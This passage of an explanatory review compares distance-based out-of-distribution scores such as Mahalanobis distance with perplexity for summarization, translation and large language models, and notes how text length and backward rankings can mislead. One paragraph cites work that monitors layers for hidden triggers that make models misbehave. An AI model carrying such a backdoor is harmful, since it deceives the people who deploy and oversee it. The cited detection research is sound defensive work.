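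A detector could get the perfect scores in the first row from format alone, because discussion posts and sentence pairs differ in length and format as well as in subject. The held-out topics are a more informative test, and there the pretrained MD was close to chance. RMD might have helped, as it did with pretrained BERT on CLINC150, but the comparison doesn't include it.

### Summaries and translations

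Ren, Luo and colleagues tested models that write text. Their summarization model, PEGASUS, was pretrained on general text and fine-tuned on BBC news articles. They computed distances for the input, by averaging the vectors of the part of the network that reads the article, and for the output, by averaging those of the part that writes the summary. The AUROC for three OOD datasets was:

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Other news publishers | Chat dialogues |
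|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 42.4% | 66.5% | 85.1% |
| MD, input | 65.1% | 79.9% | 99.5% |
| RMD, input | 82.8% | 93.0% | 99.9% |
| MD, output | 94.4% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| RMD, output | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% |

Perplexity was worse than chance on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. One reason may be that the model summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", a failure the paper describes. A model can assign high probability to a stock phrase like this.

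Hofmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same architecture and datasets, and some results changed a lot. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, MD on the output reached only 62.7%. The earlier study fitted its Gaussian to summaries written by people, and the later one probably fitted it to the model's own, which may explain the difference. On English-to-French translation, the AUROC of perplexity for computing texts was 34.3% in the first study and 91.3% in the second. The two translation models were trained separately, one for 2 million steps and the other for 100,000. Comparisons of distances with perplexity can therefore depend as much on the model and the code as on the scores.

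In their own experiments, learned token weights worked better than averages. For summarization inputs, the average AUROC over four datasets was 98.9% with learned weights, 88.4% with MD and 80.4% with the neighbor score. All the distance scores did worse on translation, but perplexity did better, with an average AUROC of 63.8% on summarization and 72.3% on translation. On translation outputs, learned weights reached 77.4%, the neighbor score 74.4% and MD 71.5%.

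### An unfamiliar input is not a wrong answer

An OOD detector estimates whether an input is unfamiliar, but an operator usually wants to know whether the model's answer is wrong. Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers often occur together, but a model can answer an unfamiliar question correctly or a familiar one incorrectly.

Suppose a model answers 500 familiar questions and gets 100 wrong, and answers 500 unfamiliar questions and gets 250 wrong. A detector that gives every unfamiliar question the same high score and every familiar question the same low score has an AUROC of 100% for detecting unfamiliar questions, but 66% for detecting wrong answers, counting ties as half. Among the familiar questions alone, its AUROC for detecting wrong answers is 50%, because they all have the same score.

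Ren, Luo and colleagues found much the same with real summaries. They asked people to rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale from 1 to 5, and measured how well each score ranked the summaries by quality. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders:

| Score | BBC articles only | All four datasets |
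|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| RMD, input | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| RMD, output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and output RMD combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Within the BBC articles, the distances contained almost no information about summary quality. Across all four datasets, they predicted quality better than perplexity did, probably because the distances differed between datasets and the summaries were worse on unfamiliar ones. The combined score adds a summary's percentile ranks for perplexity and distance, so ranks of 30 and 90 give a score of 120.

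The paper uses this for selective generation, in which the system withholds the outputs it expects to be worst. The combined score gave the highest average quality at almost every share of withheld outputs. Unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to poor outputs, as legal texts show. Input RMD had an AUROC of 38.9% on them, which counts as a failure of OOD detection. But the model translated legal texts better than the other unfamiliar ones, so a detector that flagged them would have withheld good translations.

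### Large language models

Familiar inputs are harder to define for general-purpose chatbots. Hofmann and colleagues point out that developers keep the training data private, the data cover almost every subject, and training has several phases that use different data. Researchers have mostly responded by choosing their own reference set, which determines what the distance measures.

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, use correct answers as the reference, so that a large distance should indicate a wrong answer. They note that distances based on one averaged vector per answer had done worse than trivial baselines at this task. Their method, tested on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion, works as follows:

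1. It collects the model's answers to training questions and keeps the token vectors of the correct ones.
2. It fits one Gaussian to these vectors in each layer.
3. For a new answer, it computes each token's Mahalanobis distance in each layer and averages over the tokens.
4. It reduces the layer scores to ten numbers with principal component analysis, and a linear regression trained on other answers of known quality predicts how good the new answer is.

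They report substantial improvements over earlier methods on eleven datasets. However, the regression learns from answers already marked right or wrong, so its success doesn't show that distance from familiar text reveals errors. *LPDS* (2026) also measures the distance to correct answers, using 200 variations of a problem that the model solved. With thousands of features, the covariance matrix of 200 vectors has no inverse, so the result depends on how the code handles this.

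Researchers do not agree on which layer is best. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a collection of uncertainty methods, suggests the last one. *LPDS* uses a layer about two-thirds through the model, and Vazhentsev and colleagues cite evidence that middle layers may suit models of this kind better. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Its method monitors every layer because the signal was strongest in the middle layers of Llama 3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma 2.

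The same paper found the clearest anomalies in low-variance dimensions, as Podolskiy and colleagues had for intents. It divides each feature by its standard deviation, which stops a few high-variance features from dominating the distance but ignores unusual combinations of features. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests both the full Mahalanobis distance and a version that uses only the directions of largest variance. Both papers try to detect abnormal behavior, so their results may not apply to detecting unfamiliar questions.

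### Text length and backward rankings

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) shows, on models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters, that differences in length can make a result on text misleading. One score based on changes across layers separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 91.9%, but only 53.0% when the two groups had similar lengths. Another score had an AUROC of 82.8% on the same task before length matching and 84.8% after, so length does not explain every success.

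The second problem is that a distance can rank inputs backwards, placing unfamiliar ones closer than familiar ones. Saghir summarized each text by nine features that describe how its vectors change from layer to layer, and fitted a Gaussian to non-hateful tweets. On hateful tweets of similar length, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 44.4%, below the 50% expected from chance. A linear classifier trained on the same features with labels reached 64.4%, so the features did contain some information about which tweets were hateful.

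The reason is the same as in the earlier example of OOD features with 10% less variance. The hateful tweets' center was further from the reference mean than the other tweets' center, but the hateful tweets varied less around their center, so their average squared distance was smaller. When Saghir gave the hateful tweets the same spread as the others, the AUROC rose to 54.5%, but the same change lowered the AUROC on spam.

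These results come from a single-author preprint that used labels to help choose the features. Ten earlier evaluations on other data showed no further clear reversal. Hateful tweets are also fairly familiar to a model trained on web text, so the finding may be more relevant to content filters than to OOD detection.

### Testing whether the image findings carry over

A test needs a model with public training data, so that researchers can check which subjects the data cover. They could write questions about familiar subjects and about subjects missing from the data, match the two groups for length and format, and mark every answer as right or wrong. They would then compute perplexity on each answer, along with MD, RMD and the neighbor score in every layer and with each way of combining tokens. For each score, they would calculate one AUROC for detecting unfamiliar subjects and another for detecting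 wrong answers about familiar subjects.

This test could check whether three findings from image models also hold for language models. First, RMD should clearly beat MD on the pretrained model and lose its lead after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Second, normalization should help only where the lengths of the vectors vary a lot. It would probably help little in the fine-tuned RoBERTa of Podolskiy and colleagues, where the lengths of the class means varied by about 1%. Third, the two properties that Janiak and colleagues measured on image features, local intrinsic dimensionality and the slope of the variances, should predict which language models suit MD. Researchers can compute both from ID texts alone, so they could publish these predictions before running any detector.
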